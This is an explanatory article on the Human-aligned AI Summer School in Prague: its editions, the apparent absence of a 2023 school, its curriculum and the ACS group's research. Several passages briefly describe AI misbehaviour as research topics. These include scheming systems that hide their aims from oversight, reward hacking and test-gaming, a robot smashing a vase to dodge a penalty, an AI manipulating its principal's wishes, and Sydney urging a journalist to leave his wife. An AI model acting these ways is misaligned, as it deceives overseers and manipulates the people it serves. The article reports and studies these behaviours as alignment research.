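# The Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague: the years around 2023

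## What the school is, and whether it was held in 2023

The Human-aligned AI Summer School (HAAISS) is a four-day school on AI alignment held in Prague in July or August. It began in 2018, and its organisers announced a sixth edition for July 2026. Its record shows no 2023 edition. The organisers called the July 2024 school the fourth, and the schools in 2018, 2019 and 2022 account for the first three, though people occasionally mention one in 2023.

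AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. After attending the 2022 school, Rachum (2022) described the aim more starkly in *Research update*, as keeping a future artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad human-level abilities, from being hostile to humans. Much of the field now works on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to act as assistants or agents. Interpretability is research into what goes on inside a trained model. A system has agency when its behaviour is well described as pursuing goals, and by that definition a company can have agency as well as a person.

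*Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* (2026) describes an event for researchers, doctoral students, people who work on machine learning outside universities, and talented students. The organisers expect everyone to understand current machine learning before they arrive. The teaching is mostly technical and focuses more on approaches and frameworks than on the newest results. Much of the time is spent on lectures, but there are also smaller workshops, expert panels and informal discussions of possible projects.

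That makes it a school in the ordinary academic sense. The distinction mattered in 2018 because the AI Safety Camp, another alignment event, was also coming to Prague. At the camp, small teams of participants carry out their own research projects. Linda Linsefors, co-author of a report on the first camp, said that the camp has no teachers and is not a summer school, unlike the event due in Prague that August. The two events shared many organisers and participants, so a reader of old announcements can easily confuse them.

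Part of the school's purpose is to bring newcomers into the field. Many of the people Rachum met in 2022 did not officially work on alignment. They came from neighbouring disciplines, and some hoped to move into alignment gradually, though there were few positions. Rachum called this a chicken-and-egg problem and saw the school as one attempt to solve it.

### The ACS group

The school has links to the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague. The group studies alignment in settings where many agents interact, including agents made up of smaller ones. Its core members, Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak, introduced it in 2022 in *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, which they wrote with Gavin Leech. Leech and Mihaly Barasz were the group's initial collaborators.

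The group's academic host is the university's Center for Theoretical Study, a small interdisciplinary institute whose experts work in fields ranging from statistical physics and evolutionary biology to cultural anthropology and phenomenology. A nonprofit also supports the group. The founders said they wanted a university host for easy access to the knowledge of academics in other fields, and for critics who would hold them to good academic norms. They could also supervise master's and doctoral theses there, so students could work on alignment with little harm to their academic careers. The nonprofit gave them more flexibility and let them pay competitive salaries. When the group announced itself, it was already fully funded and was looking for researchers, students and a project manager.

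The school began in 2018, four years before the ACS group was founded. Its organiser that year was the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, the national branch of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The group's founding in 2022 is therefore no reason to assume that the school was held every summer afterwards.

The school and the group are connected by location and subject. Privacy Salon's calendar entry, *Human-aligned AI Summer School*, gives the venue as the Center for Theoretical Study, which also hosts the group. In *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* (2025), the organisers listed multi-agent dynamics and theories of agency among the research areas they would cover, and the group works on both. These connections don't establish that the group formally organised every edition.

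### The editions and the organisers' count

Six schools are on record, counting the one announced for 2026.

| Year | Dates | Place in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | August | First, according to a participant |
| 2019 | Next to a workshop of 28 July to 3 August | Second, by inference |
| 2022 | 4–7 August | Third, by inference |
| 2024 | 17–20 July | Fourth, according to the organisers |
| 2025 | 22–25 July | Fifth, according to the organisers |
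| 2026 | 13–16 July | Sixth, according to the organisers |

The first edition of the school can be dated to August 2018. A participant summarised about fifteen hours of its lectures the week after the school, calling it the first edition but giving no year. In the discussion beneath the summary, someone explained how the school differed from the AI Safety Camp, which was coming to Prague in October. Linsefors and a co-author gave the camp's dates as 4–14 October 2018 and added that the Czech association would run the school in August. A visitor to a large AI conference in Prague in 2018 also mentioned the school as a recent event and the camp as an upcoming one.

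The evidence for 2019 is less direct, because it comes from the organisers of another event. Epistea, a Prague organisation concerned with rationality and how groups form beliefs, invited people to a week-long workshop in the countryside near the city. In the invitation, *Epistea Summer Experiment* (2019), the organisers gave the dates as 28 July to 3 August and said they had avoided a clash with the school so that people could attend both. This shows only what they planned, but in a later published account of the workshop, its team listed running it back to back with the school as a mistake, because it had made the logistics very hard on them. The school therefore did take place, either just before 28 July or just after 3 August, though the two accounts do not establish which.

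The 2022 school is easier to date. That June, prg.ai, an organisation whose members include Prague universities and AI companies, listed it for 4–7 August in the calendar of *prg.ai newsletter #25*. The same issue carried a call for volunteers to prepare the venues and help with logistics. In a message of 31 August, Rachum reported having attended the school, given a talk there and met other researchers, which indicates that it went ahead.

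The organisers' numbering suggests that no school was held in the summer of 2023. They advertised the school of 17–20 July 2024 as the fourth, and the schools of 2018, 2019 and 2022 account for the three before it. A school in 2023 would have made the 2024 one the fifth, but they called the July 2025 school the fifth, in *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025*, and the July 2026 school the sixth.

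### How far the argument goes

The edition numbers imply that the school skipped 2023, but the organisers do not say so in their announcements for 2024, 2025 or 2026, and they give no reason for the gap. The same reasoning rules out numbered editions in 2020 and 2021.

The inference fails if one of the three earlier schools did not count as an edition, since that would leave an edition number unassigned. The 2019 school is the most doubtful of the three, because the evidence for it comes from the organisers of another event and no participant's report or programme backs it up. But those organisers explicitly named the school when they looked back on that summer, and they had good reason to remember it because it had caused them so much trouble. Even an unassigned number would not show that a school took place in 2023, since the number could belong to a school in 2020 or 2021.

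The organisers could also have miscounted, but this is unlikely, because they had only a handful of events to number and the previous school would have been held only a year earlier. The later announcements make a miscount slightly less likely, since the organisers had two more chances to correct it and did not. These announcements are not independent confirmation, because whoever wrote "fifth" in 2025 presumably added one to the previous year's number.

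A third possibility is that a smaller gathering took place in 2023 under a similar name, and the organisers left it out of their numbering. The count rules out only a regular edition, which is what people would normally mean by "the 2023 school".

*prg.ai newsletter #34* (2023) offers some evidence that the school was not held that year. prg.ai published it in June, as the last issue before a summer break that ran until September. Every dated edition of the school falls in July or August, so a 2023 school should have appeared in this issue, but it is not there. prg.ai had listed the school the year before and was still interested in AI safety, since the same issue advertised a hackathon on the subject.

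The omission fits the organisers' numbering, but it is weaker evidence and would prove little on its own. The editors chose events for their readers and did not try to list them all. They also left out the European Agent Systems Summer School, which the Czech Technical University was about to host in Prague that July, even though they reported other news from the faculty organising it. They could have missed or passed over a smaller school on alignment in the same way.

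The Privacy Salon entry seems to describe the 2022 school, though it shows no year and could be mistaken for evidence of a 2023 edition. It encourages applications "this year" from researchers in evolutionary biology, behavioural economics and statistical mechanics, the same three fields prg.ai named when it announced the August 2022 school. The entry's place in the calendar, between entries dated 31 July and 5 August, also fits a school that opened on 4 August.

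### What did take place in Prague in 2023

Several events in 2023 resembled the school in some way. There is no evidence that any of them led to the idea of a 2023 edition, but someone trying to identify an event from memory or an old calendar entry may find it among them.

The closest in form was the 23rd European Agent Systems Summer School, held in Prague from 17 to 21 July. Like the alignment school, it offered courses by leading experts and time for informal meetings (Faculty of Information Technology, Czech Technical University, *23rd European Agent Systems Summer School*, 2023). It also opened on the same date as the alignment school would a year later. Its subject was autonomous systems, and it ran under the auspices of the European Association for Multi-Agent Systems. An "agent" in that field is typically a program or robot that acts on its own and often has to coordinate with others.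 The field overlaps with alignment research, but the two schools have separate organisers and histories, and the alignment school had been held only three times by then.

A secondary school in the Smíchov district ran an AI summer school on the same dates, 17 to 21 July. It was for teenagers who wanted to learn about AI and did not mind some programming, so it resembled the alignment school only in name and season.

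The hackathon in the prg.ai newsletter was closer to the school in subject. The Czech branch of the effective altruism movement, the same community the alignment school came from in 2018, scheduled it for 30 June to 2 July as part of an international series called Alignment Jam. Participants were to work on AI safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing how safely different systems behave. Anyone who missed the deadline could still join a working group that planned to spend the summer on better ways of evaluating LLMs. A weekend of building tests differs from four days of lectures, but the hackathon could fairly be described as an "alignment event in Prague in summer 2023".

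Epistea announced a Prague Fall Season for 1 September to 10 December 2023 at Fixed Point, its Prague venue. The season was to bring together people working on existential security (the prevention of catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple humanity), rationality, epistemics and effective altruism. The main event was to be a ten-week residency, from 18 September to 25 November, for six to ten teams of three to five people. Each team would finish with a product such as a paper or a workshop. A pilot in the autumn of 2022 had drawn 25 long-term residents and more than 300 international visitors, so by 2023 many people interested in AI safety had spent time in Prague for something other than the school. Epistea compared the residency to existing fellowships for alignment researchers, but its teams would work on epistemics and applied rationality instead, although projects that also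 helped with alignment were welcome.

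## The schools before and after 2023: topics, speakers, admission and reception

The mix of lectures, workshops and panels has barely changed since 2022, and the organisers have described it in almost the same words each time. The topics changed much more, as the field moved from abstract models of rational agents to commercial LLMs.

In 2018 a commenter writing as one of the organisers described a drawback of the format. The school offered talks, coffee breaks and social events, but no substantial time for participants' own research. AI Safety Camp did offer research time, but had hardly any structured programme, no university backing and no coffee breaks. The commenter thought the organisers might try a mixture one day, but the later announcements still describe a taught school.

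### What the first school taught

The 2018 lectures are the best documented of any edition, thanks to the participant's summary. The participant wrote it from memory and warned that it was incomplete, but it gives a fair idea of the lectures' level.

Daniel Filan lectured on value learning, the attempt to infer what people value from what they do. The main technique was inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that increases a given numerical reward, while the inverse problem starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward that best explains it. One version updates the probabilities of a range of candidate rewards as evidence comes in, but solving a separate planning problem for a great many candidates takes too much computation to be practical. Another version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, makes the probability of a course of action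 proportional to the exponential of its reward. This makes better actions more likely while still allowing for mistakes, and the calculations are easier to approximate.

The lectures also covered reasons to doubt the whole approach. The results depend heavily on the assumed model of human rationality, and the true reward may not be among the candidates. It is often unclear what counts as an action, for instance in a football game.

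Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also does not account for the possibility that the person is deliberately teaching. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does, by modelling a game in which a human and an AI are both scored by the human's reward. The human then has a reason to demonstrate preferences clearly, even if that means acting more slowly than usual. In the related off-switch game, an AI that is uncertain what a person wants has a reason to let the person turn it off, because that decision is useful information about what the person wants.

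Victoria Krakovna spoke about side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way to doing something useful. A simple remedy is to penalise any difference between the actual outcome and what would have happened had the robot done nothing. But a robot rewarded for saving a vase that was about to break can collect the reward and then smash the vase to avoid the penalty, because the vase would have broken without its help. A measure called relative reachability instead penalises the robot for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been by default. Smashing the vase incurs a penalty because it makes every future with an intact vase unreachable. The method produced safe behaviour in small grid-based test worlds, but how to define the default, and whether any of this would work for a very capable system, remained open questions.

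Abram Demski gave two talks on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an ideal agent would be like, and Daniel Braun spoke on bounded rationality, or choosing well with limited information and computation. Demski's first talk puzzled several people, including the attendee who wrote the summary, and they asked him afterwards what it had meant. As that attendee understood it, a particular choice of axioms for decision theory has a counter-intuitive consequence that causes problems for agents designed to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The second talk was more general and dealt with agents that are part of the world they reason about.

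None of this required an LLM. The examples involved robots, planning problems and grid worlds, and the difficulty was specifying or inferring a reward.

### The 2022 school

The organisers sought much the same audience in 2022 as in 2026. According to *prg.ai newsletter #25*, they assumed that everyone would already understand reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

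Knowledge of alignment was only recommended. The Privacy Salon entry suggests a basic grasp of the problem and of three technical concepts: interpretability, specification gaming and instrumental goals. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the letter of its objective in a way its designers did not want, like the robot with the vase. Instrumental goals are intermediate aims that help with almost any final aim, such as acquiring money or avoiding being switched off. Someone who knew the arguments about AI risk but had never studied machine learning would therefore have had much more to learn than a machine-learning researcher new to alignment, who could have prepared with some reading.

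The invitation to evolutionary biologists, behavioural economists and specialists in statistical mechanics complicates this a little, since few of them would have had the usual training in machine learning. The organisers wanted them to apply what they knew to alignment. They did not explain why they chose those three fields, but each has an obvious use. Evolution is an optimisation process that produced creatures with goals of their own. Behavioural economists study how people's choices systematically depart from rational ones, which matters when inferring values from behaviour. Statistical mechanics explains how large-scale regularities arise from many small interacting parts, and the ACS group was about to ask similar questions about groups of agents. The organisers did not repeat the invitation in their announcements for 2024, 2025 or 2026.

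Some of the money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work intended to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund's grants report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists a $110,000 grant awarded to Tomáš Gavenčiak in March 2022 to organise a four-day school for 150 participants. This is about $730 per planned place, although the grant may not have covered the whole budget and there is no attendance figure. The grant description identifies the school as the third, which previously had to be inferred.

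The fund did not publish its reasons for the grant, and Bergal and colleagues gave the school only one line in a table. They did give a detailed justification for funding SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and reported that the vast majority of its fellows described a positive experience.

No speaker list for 2022 has turned up. Rachum is the only speaker from that year who can be named with confidence, because he mentioned his own talk.

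The fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less funding was available for projects of this kind. It estimated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. A school in the summer of 2023 would have been harder to fund than its predecessor, which might help explain the gap, but nothing from the organisers confirms this.

### The 2024 school

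When the school returned in July 2024, its programme centred on LLMs. The organisers announced six topics, beginning with an overview of the alignment problem and current approaches to it. Of all the schools held, this one comes closest to a course on LLM alignment, interpretability and multi-agent systems, so someone who remembers such a course in Prague "around 2023" may well be thinking of this one.

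The second topic was how developers align LLMs, and where their methods fall short. The organisers named two methods. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score, r. The standard assumption is that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

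P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's score rises further above the other answer's. In the last step, the developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the LLM so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the LLM tends to produce odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

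Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons but does away with the separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical shortcut. If an LLM has reached the best possible trade-off between score and drift, the score of any answer can be read off from how much more likely the answer has become:

r(A) = β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) + a constant

Here π(A) and π₀(A) are the probabilities that the trained LLM and the original model, respectively, give answer A, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Developers can put this expression into the first formula and train the LLM directly to make the raters' choices probable. DPO is simpler to run because it trains one network instead of two and has no reinforcement learning stage.

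It does not improve the comparisons. Raters respond to style as well as substance, so they can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one, and both methods then train the LLM to be fluent. The raters also may not represent the people who will use the system. The school had encountered this difficulty before. In 2018 Filan told his audience that inferences about human values are only as good as the model of human behaviour behind them, and RLHF depends on a very simple model of that kind.

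The third and fourth topics were two ways of checking the result. Evaluations measure what a system does, for example by giving it tasks on which it could cheat and recording how often it does. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the system. Researchers need both because two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and may then behave differently in untested situations. The organisers grouped interpretability with the "science of deep learning", the study of why trained networks turn out as they do.

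The fifth topic was alignment theory, which the organisers contrasted with "prosaic" alignment, the work on existing systems. Theorists hope for a deeper understanding that will still apply when the systems change. Demski's 2018 lectures belonged to this branch, which had been one of the main subjects of the first school and was now one of six topics.

For the last topic, alignment among many agents, the organisers asked what an AI should be aligned to. RLHF and DPO don't handle disagreement between people well, because they fit a single pattern of preferences to everyone's comparisons. The organisers argued that in most realistic settings several parties have a stake in the outcome and many AI systems interact, so a solution that works for one person and one machine is incomplete.

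The organisers had confirmed some speakers when they opened applications and promised to add more, but no list of the 2024 lecturers has been found.

### How the programme moved on

In 2025 the organisers grouped the subjects into three areas. The first, technical research, kept evaluations and interpretability and added two newer lines of work. One is scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. The other is model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers train to have some fault, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it under controlled conditions.

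The second area was strategy, which had not been among the topics of 2024. It covered how soon powerful AI might arrive, how governments and companies might handle it, and economic models of its development. It also included gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state as AI systems take over the work, without a sudden seizure of power. The third area was theory, which covered cooperation among many agents, theories of agency, bounded rationality and realistic models of goal-directed behaviour.

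This is the only recent edition with a full list of confirmed speakers, which has ten names. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was to speak remotely, and Noah Siegel came from Google DeepMind. Standa Fort had worked at both companies and was now at a start-up. Fazl Barez and Lewis Hammond came from Oxford, and Hammond also belonged to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Jan Kulveit of the ACS group and Vojta Kovarik of the Czech Technical University both worked in Prague. Gavin Leech, one of the ACS group's first collaborators, was by then at Cambridge and Arb Research. The other two speakers were Nathaniel Sauerberg of the University of Texas at Austin and Torben Swoboda of KU Leuven and Vlerick Business School.

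For 2026 the organisers proposed to examine how each of the classic arguments for AI risk had held up against a decade of evidence. These include arguments about sudden jumps in ability, mesa-optimisation and scheming. Mesa-optimisation occurs when training produces a system that pursues its own objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. A scheming system hides its aims to get through training and oversight.

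The training part of the programme had moved well beyond RLHF and DPO, to character training, mid-training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Character training aims to give an assistant stable traits and values. Mid-training is a stage between the initial training on huge amounts of text and the final adjustments. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human ratings with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct, so a fluent but wrong answer gets no reward. The method works only where such a check exists, and a system can still learn to pass the tests without doing the task. This is a form of specification gaming, which the 2022 participants were expected to have read about.

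The organisers also widened the study of what AI systems are like, from the mechanics of individual networks to "LLM psychology". Another topic, representational alignment, uses "alignment" in a different sense. It concerns whether capable systems trained separately end up representing the world in similar ways. If they do, and if people represent it similarly too, it should be easier to find human concepts inside a model and to convey to it what people mean. The final topic extended the multi-agent question of 2024 to how to align a whole civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems after artificial general intelligence arrives.

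The organisers announced the 2026 school before they had confirmed the speakers. They referred applicants to recordings from earlier years for an idea of the standard.

### Getting in, and what people made of it

From 2024 onwards the organisers judged applications as they arrived, not after a single deadline. They published the detailed programme only shortly before the event, so applicants in 2024 and 2025 had to decide from a list of topics, some of the speakers' names and the previous school's programme. Gavenčiak, who had received the 2022 grant and was a core member of the ACS group, posted the announcements for all three of these years.

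In late June 2025, about four weeks before the school opened, the organisers said that they still had room and some extra money to support participants. They described the people they had already accepted as a very strong group, and asked for help in reaching technical students and researchers who were new to alignment but well trained in machine learning, mathematics or computer science. They published no applicant numbers that would show whether places remained because demand was weak, because they were selective or because they had planned for a large school. The following year they expected most places to be filled by mid-June and urged people to apply early.

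Few accounts describe how the schools went. One participant wrote up the 2018 lectures partly because the memories were already fading after three days, and was unsure how much would last. That is believable after fifteen hours of technical talks, and it points to a weakness of a lecture-based school that the camp, with its long stretches of independent work, would not have shared. The participant still thought the material worth setting out at length for people who had not attended. Epistea's complaint about the logistics in 2019 was about its own team's workload, not the quality of the teaching.

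No acceptance rate, participant survey or study of what former participants went on to do has been found for any edition. A study of former participants would be the most useful of these, because the school exists partly to bring people into the field. Without one, it is unclear how many of the newcomers Rachum met in 2022 entered it.

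## What the organisers were saying about language models and agency

The school's organisers and lecturers were interested in ideas including bounded rationality, the comparison of LLMs with brains, and agents made of other agents. Each differs in part from the usual picture of an agent as a single mind with settled goals and unlimited time to think. Only bounded rationality is documented as the subject of a lecture at the school. Kulveit compared LLMs with brains at a different Prague event in 2023, and the ACS group described its work on composite agents in its founding announcement.

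### Bounded rationality

Daniel Braun lectured on the subject in 2018. According to the participant's summary, he began with the resources needed to narrow a broad set of options to one, and arrived at a trade-off between the utility of a choice and the information needed to make it. The theory was partly his own, and *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) cites his earlier papers with Ortega for its central formula.

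*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) models a limited thinker as an agent that pursues its goal until something interrupts it at a moment it could not foresee. To an observer, the agent seems to trade off the value of its choice against the effort of thinking, although it never calculates this trade-off. The paper rejects a model in which the agent calculates the best trade-off, because that also takes thought, often more than the original problem, and the agent would have to weigh that effort as well, and so on without end.

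The paper models effort as a random search, such as drawing straws from a huge pile until one is long enough. If one straw in a hundred is long enough, the search takes 100 draws on average. The measure of effort should depend only on how rare an acceptable straw is, increase with rarity, and add up across the stages of a search. Only a logarithm meets all these conditions. A target ten times rarer therefore adds a fixed amount to the measured effort, even though it takes ten times as many draws, so the logarithm is a better measure of information than of time.

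The agent then behaves as if it were maximising

E[U] − (1/β) · KL(p‖p₀)

Here E[U] is expected utility, and p₀ and p are the agent's choice probabilities before and after deliberation. KL(p‖p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/p₀) under p. It is zero if deliberation changes nothing and grows as p moves away from p₀. A higher β lowers the penalty for using information. The best p is proportional to p₀ · exp(βU).

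An agent with no initial leaning towards either of two options, worth 1 and 0, can reach the right probabilities by drawing options at random until it accepts one. It always accepts the option worth 1, and accepts the option worth 0 with probability exp(−β).

| β | Probability of choosing the better option | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

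At β = 1, an agent does better by choosing the better option with probability 0.73 than by always choosing it. Certainty brings a utility of 1, but subtracting an information penalty of log 2, about 0.69, leaves 0.31. Choosing at random carries no penalty and brings 0.50, while choosing the better option with probability 0.73 leaves 0.62 after the penalty. Habit also affects the result. If the agent starts with only a 10% chance of picking the better option, deliberation raises that to just 23%.

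LLM training uses the same mathematics. In RLHF, the reward model's score is the utility and the original model is p₀, so the penalty for drifting away from that model is an information cost. (The β in the DPO formula multiplies the penalty, so it corresponds to 1/β here.) Researchers usually model human raters as the two-option case with an even prior and β = 1, so an answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time.

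All this assumes that a single number can sum up every limit on an agent's thinking. In a talk on human planning at the same school, Filan gave a reason to doubt this. People strongly prefer to plan hierarchically, settling the broad outline before the details, and the formula does not predict this. Someone who decides to travel by train before looking at any prices may miss a cheap flight even when a lot is at stake. An AI that attributed the choice to a low β would wrongly conclude that the person cared little about money.

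### Active inference and language models

Kulveit lists bounded rationality and active inference among his research interests. He spoke about active inference on 3 June 2023 at ML Prague, a conference on practical machine learning. Laub (2023), in *Impressions and Links from MlPrague 2023 & AGI 2023*, noted that Kulveit started from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's account of the brain as a hierarchical prediction machine, compared it with machine learning, and observed that LLMs are not synchronised with the outside world as people are. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) followed that November, and Kulveit discussed the paper at length in Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). No programme or participant's report shows a lecture on active inference at the school.

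On the older view of perception, signals enter through the eyes and the brain works them up into more and more abstract representations. Predictive processing reverses the main flow. The brain constantly predicts what its senses are about to report, and mostly the errors travel inwards. Active inference adds that the same machinery produces action. Both processes reduce a quantity called free energy:

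F = KL[q(s)‖p(s)] − E_q[log p(o|s)]

In this formula, s is the state of the world, o is what the agent observes, p(s) is what it expected beforehand, and q(s) is what it believes now. The first term grows as the agent's beliefs move away from its expectations. The second is large when those beliefs explain the observation badly.

Kulveit's example is a cup of tea, and some invented numbers show how the formula works. Someone is 90% confident that they are holding a cup, but their hand feels empty. A hand holding a cup feels empty 5% of the time, and a hand without one feels empty 95% of the time. If the person's beliefs don't change, the first term is zero and F is 2.70. Perception lowers F by changing q. By Bayes' rule, confidence in holding the cup drops to 32% and F falls to 1.97, the lowest it can go while the hand feels empty. Action lowers F by changing o. The person picks up the cup,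 the hand feels full, and the original belief now gives an F of 0.35, assuming that a hand feels full whenever it doesn't feel empty.

*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes this as inverting the choice of action. The agent assumes it has achieved its goal and infers which actions would most probably have led there. Preferences and beliefs are both probability distributions, which connects the theory to Braun's lecture. If utility is the log probability of the observation and β is 1, maximising his formula is the same as minimising F. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) derives the general version of this result, but stresses that the two principles have different interpretations.

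A system that only minimised prediction error would seek out predictable surroundings and might never eat. The theory addresses this with "fixed priors", a term Kulveit dislikes. Evolution gave the brain some expectations that evidence cannot revise, such as a normal body temperature, so a cold person can remove the error only by warming up. More specific expectations develop around these, such as wearing a jacket outside at ten degrees, and they work much like goals.

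Filan doubted that perception and action were so alike, because people should change a belief that doesn't match the world but change the world when it doesn't match a desire. He asked why someone who predicts holding a cup would not simply look at a picture of a hand holding one. Kulveit replied that a still picture would not fit the rest of the person's model of the world, although in experiments people come to treat a rubber hand as their own if they see it touched in time with their real one. He said that perception and action differ at the edge of the body. A muscle that receives a prediction of how contracted it should be can contract to match, while a light receptor can only signal the error. He added that the theory predicts some wishful thinking, since the brain does not fully separate what it expects from what it wants. He said that most neuroscientists accept predictive processing,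 but that active inference is still disputed and its mathematics unfinished.

#### Where LLMs resemble brains

The resemblance begins with training, which reduces an LLM's errors in predicting text, much as perception, in the theory, reduces the brain's prediction errors. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expected LLMs to learn a good deal about the world behind the text, unlike critics who called them "stochastic parrots". They also offered an explanation of hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to present falsehoods as fact. A person sees the world from one place at one time, whereas an LLM's training data is like overheard conversation that jumps every few minutes to other speakers in another year. If someone in it draws a sword and threatens heretics, the scene could be medieval history, a fantasy novel or a video game, and the listener has to keep all the possibilities open.

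They argued that LLMs also act, because their words end up on web pages, in plans that users carry out, in other software and in the way people think. But LLMs lacked a fast way to perceive the results. Someone who moves a hand sees it move at once, whereas in 2023 a new generation of an LLM appeared about once a year, and little of its training data reflected the effects of its predecessor. The paper describes three ways to tighten this feedback loop, from the loosest to the tightest. Text written by one model can enter the next one's training data, developers can train on conversations with users, or a model can learn continuously while in use.

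Filan pointed out that an LLM already reads each word it produces, which looks like a closed loop. Kulveit agreed that the loop closes while the model is running, but compared it to short-term memory, because by default the conversation doesn't change the network. Most of what an LLM knows comes from training in which it only observes, so he guessed that it would have trouble learning about cause and effect later. In particular, an LLM may later treat a claim it invented as evidence, because its own words and the user's reach it in the same form.

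Filan also asked whether training an LLM to be a helpful assistant gives it fixed priors. Kulveit thought it does something similar, but more shallowly. A human brain develops around its fixed priors from the start, whereas developers add an assistant's character to a model that has already learned most of what it knows. This would help explain Filan's observation that anyone can strip the safety training from a large model for under a hundred dollars.

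Kulveit and colleagues predicted that as the loop tightened, LLMs would behave more like agents and become more aware of themselves. Seeing the effects of its own actions would help a model identify itself, just as someone watching a building through dozens of security cameras could find themselves on the screens most quickly by waving. They warned researchers who base safety arguments on LLMs being passive predictors that LLMs might not stay passive. The paper reports no experiments, but Kulveit told Filan that other companies' models often misidentified themselves as ChatGPT. He would expect this of systems that learn their identity from text about LLMs, though simply imitating ChatGPT's published answers would produce the same mistake.

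#### How far the contrast holds in 2026

The contrast has weakened now that models work as agents. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again perceives the effects of its actions throughout the task. Training is no longer only passive observation either, because a model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, one of the topics of the 2026 school, learns partly from the consequences of its actions.

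The remaining gap between LLMs and brains is narrower, and lies mostly in how long the effects of an action last, much less in whether the model perceives them. Kulveit and colleagues had already considered training environments of this kind and counted them as a minimal version of the loop, because nothing a model does after its release feeds back into them. A model's network still does not normally change while it works for users. Its initial training also still consists of predicting text by a vast number of authors, with no single point of view and no actions to take.

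### Agents made of agents

Kulveit counts something as an agent if a description of it in terms of goals is much shorter than a physical one, as with "the cat is chasing the mouse". A company and its employees all pass this test, so the company is an agent made up of agents. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* calls this hierarchical agency. Game theory describes relations between agents on the same level, such as two firms or two countries, and the group wanted an equally good theory of the relation between a whole and its parts. The school's later programmes mention agency and multi-agent systems, but there is no record of a lecture on hierarchical agency.

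A cult illustrates the difficulty. Its members have lost some of their agency to the group, yet they approve of what they are doing, so comparing preferences reveals no conflict. In a good family, both the family and its members gain. Existing theories capture only some of this. Social choice theory shows how votes add up to a decision, but it does not produce an agent that could want the voters to be more loyal. In a market, influence runs in both directions, but only through buying and selling, which Kulveit thought too limited. One commenter on the announcement replied that economists already have a lot of game theory about firms and their employees, but admitted that the field has few simple answers. Kulveit told Filan in 2024 that the group did not yet have a theory of its own, and called the project a moonshot. He hoped to build a theory on the mathematics of active inference.

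#### When the principal disagrees with itself

The same difficulty arises inside a single person. Many proposals assume that the principal, meaning whoever an AI is supposed to be aligned with, has consistent wishes. The announcement instead models a principal as several parts with different wants, a shared picture of the world and some way of reaching a decision. In an invented example of what can go wrong, two parts each value option A at 1 and option B at 0, while a third values A at 0 and B at 5.

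| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First part | 1 | 0 |
| Second part | 1 | 0 |
| Third part | 0 | 5 |
| Votes | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of values | 2 | 5 |

Voting picks A, and summing picks B. An AI that chose either could claim to be aligned with the principal. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, list three things that "what the principal wants" could mean: the result of the principal's own decision method, what the separate parts want, or the result of a method that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would make one part better off without making another worse off. Here the first depends on which method the principal uses, the parts disagree on the second, and the third permits both A and B. Summing also requires the parts to use a common scale. If the third part's 5 means the same as the others' 1, A wins under both methods.

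An AI could also remove the conflict by changing what the principal wants. If it persuaded the third part to stop caring about B, every method would pick A and the AI would look perfectly aligned. According to the announcement, some kinds of apparently successful alignment would give an AI a reason to do this, and putting people under such pressure could be dangerous.

Kulveit's real example was Sydney, the code name of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a journalist in 2023 that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Kulveit did not dispute that this was a failure, but Microsoft had told the model to be engaging, and the journalist may well have wanted the sensational interview he got. With enough conflicting instructions, almost any behaviour matches some reading of them. Kulveit did not think developers could leave these conflicts for future AI assistants to resolve, because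 the assistants would already have settled them in some way that nobody had chosen.

### Whether the alignment problems interact

The announcement calls the boundary between two systems with different goals an alignment interface. Examples include the boundaries between an AI and its developers and between a company and its government. Most researchers work on only one interface, often expecting a well-aligned AI to sort out politics afterwards. The group thought it quite likely that problems at different interfaces strongly affect one another. For example, an AI that was very good at modelling and persuading people would change politics even if it had no other unusual abilities.

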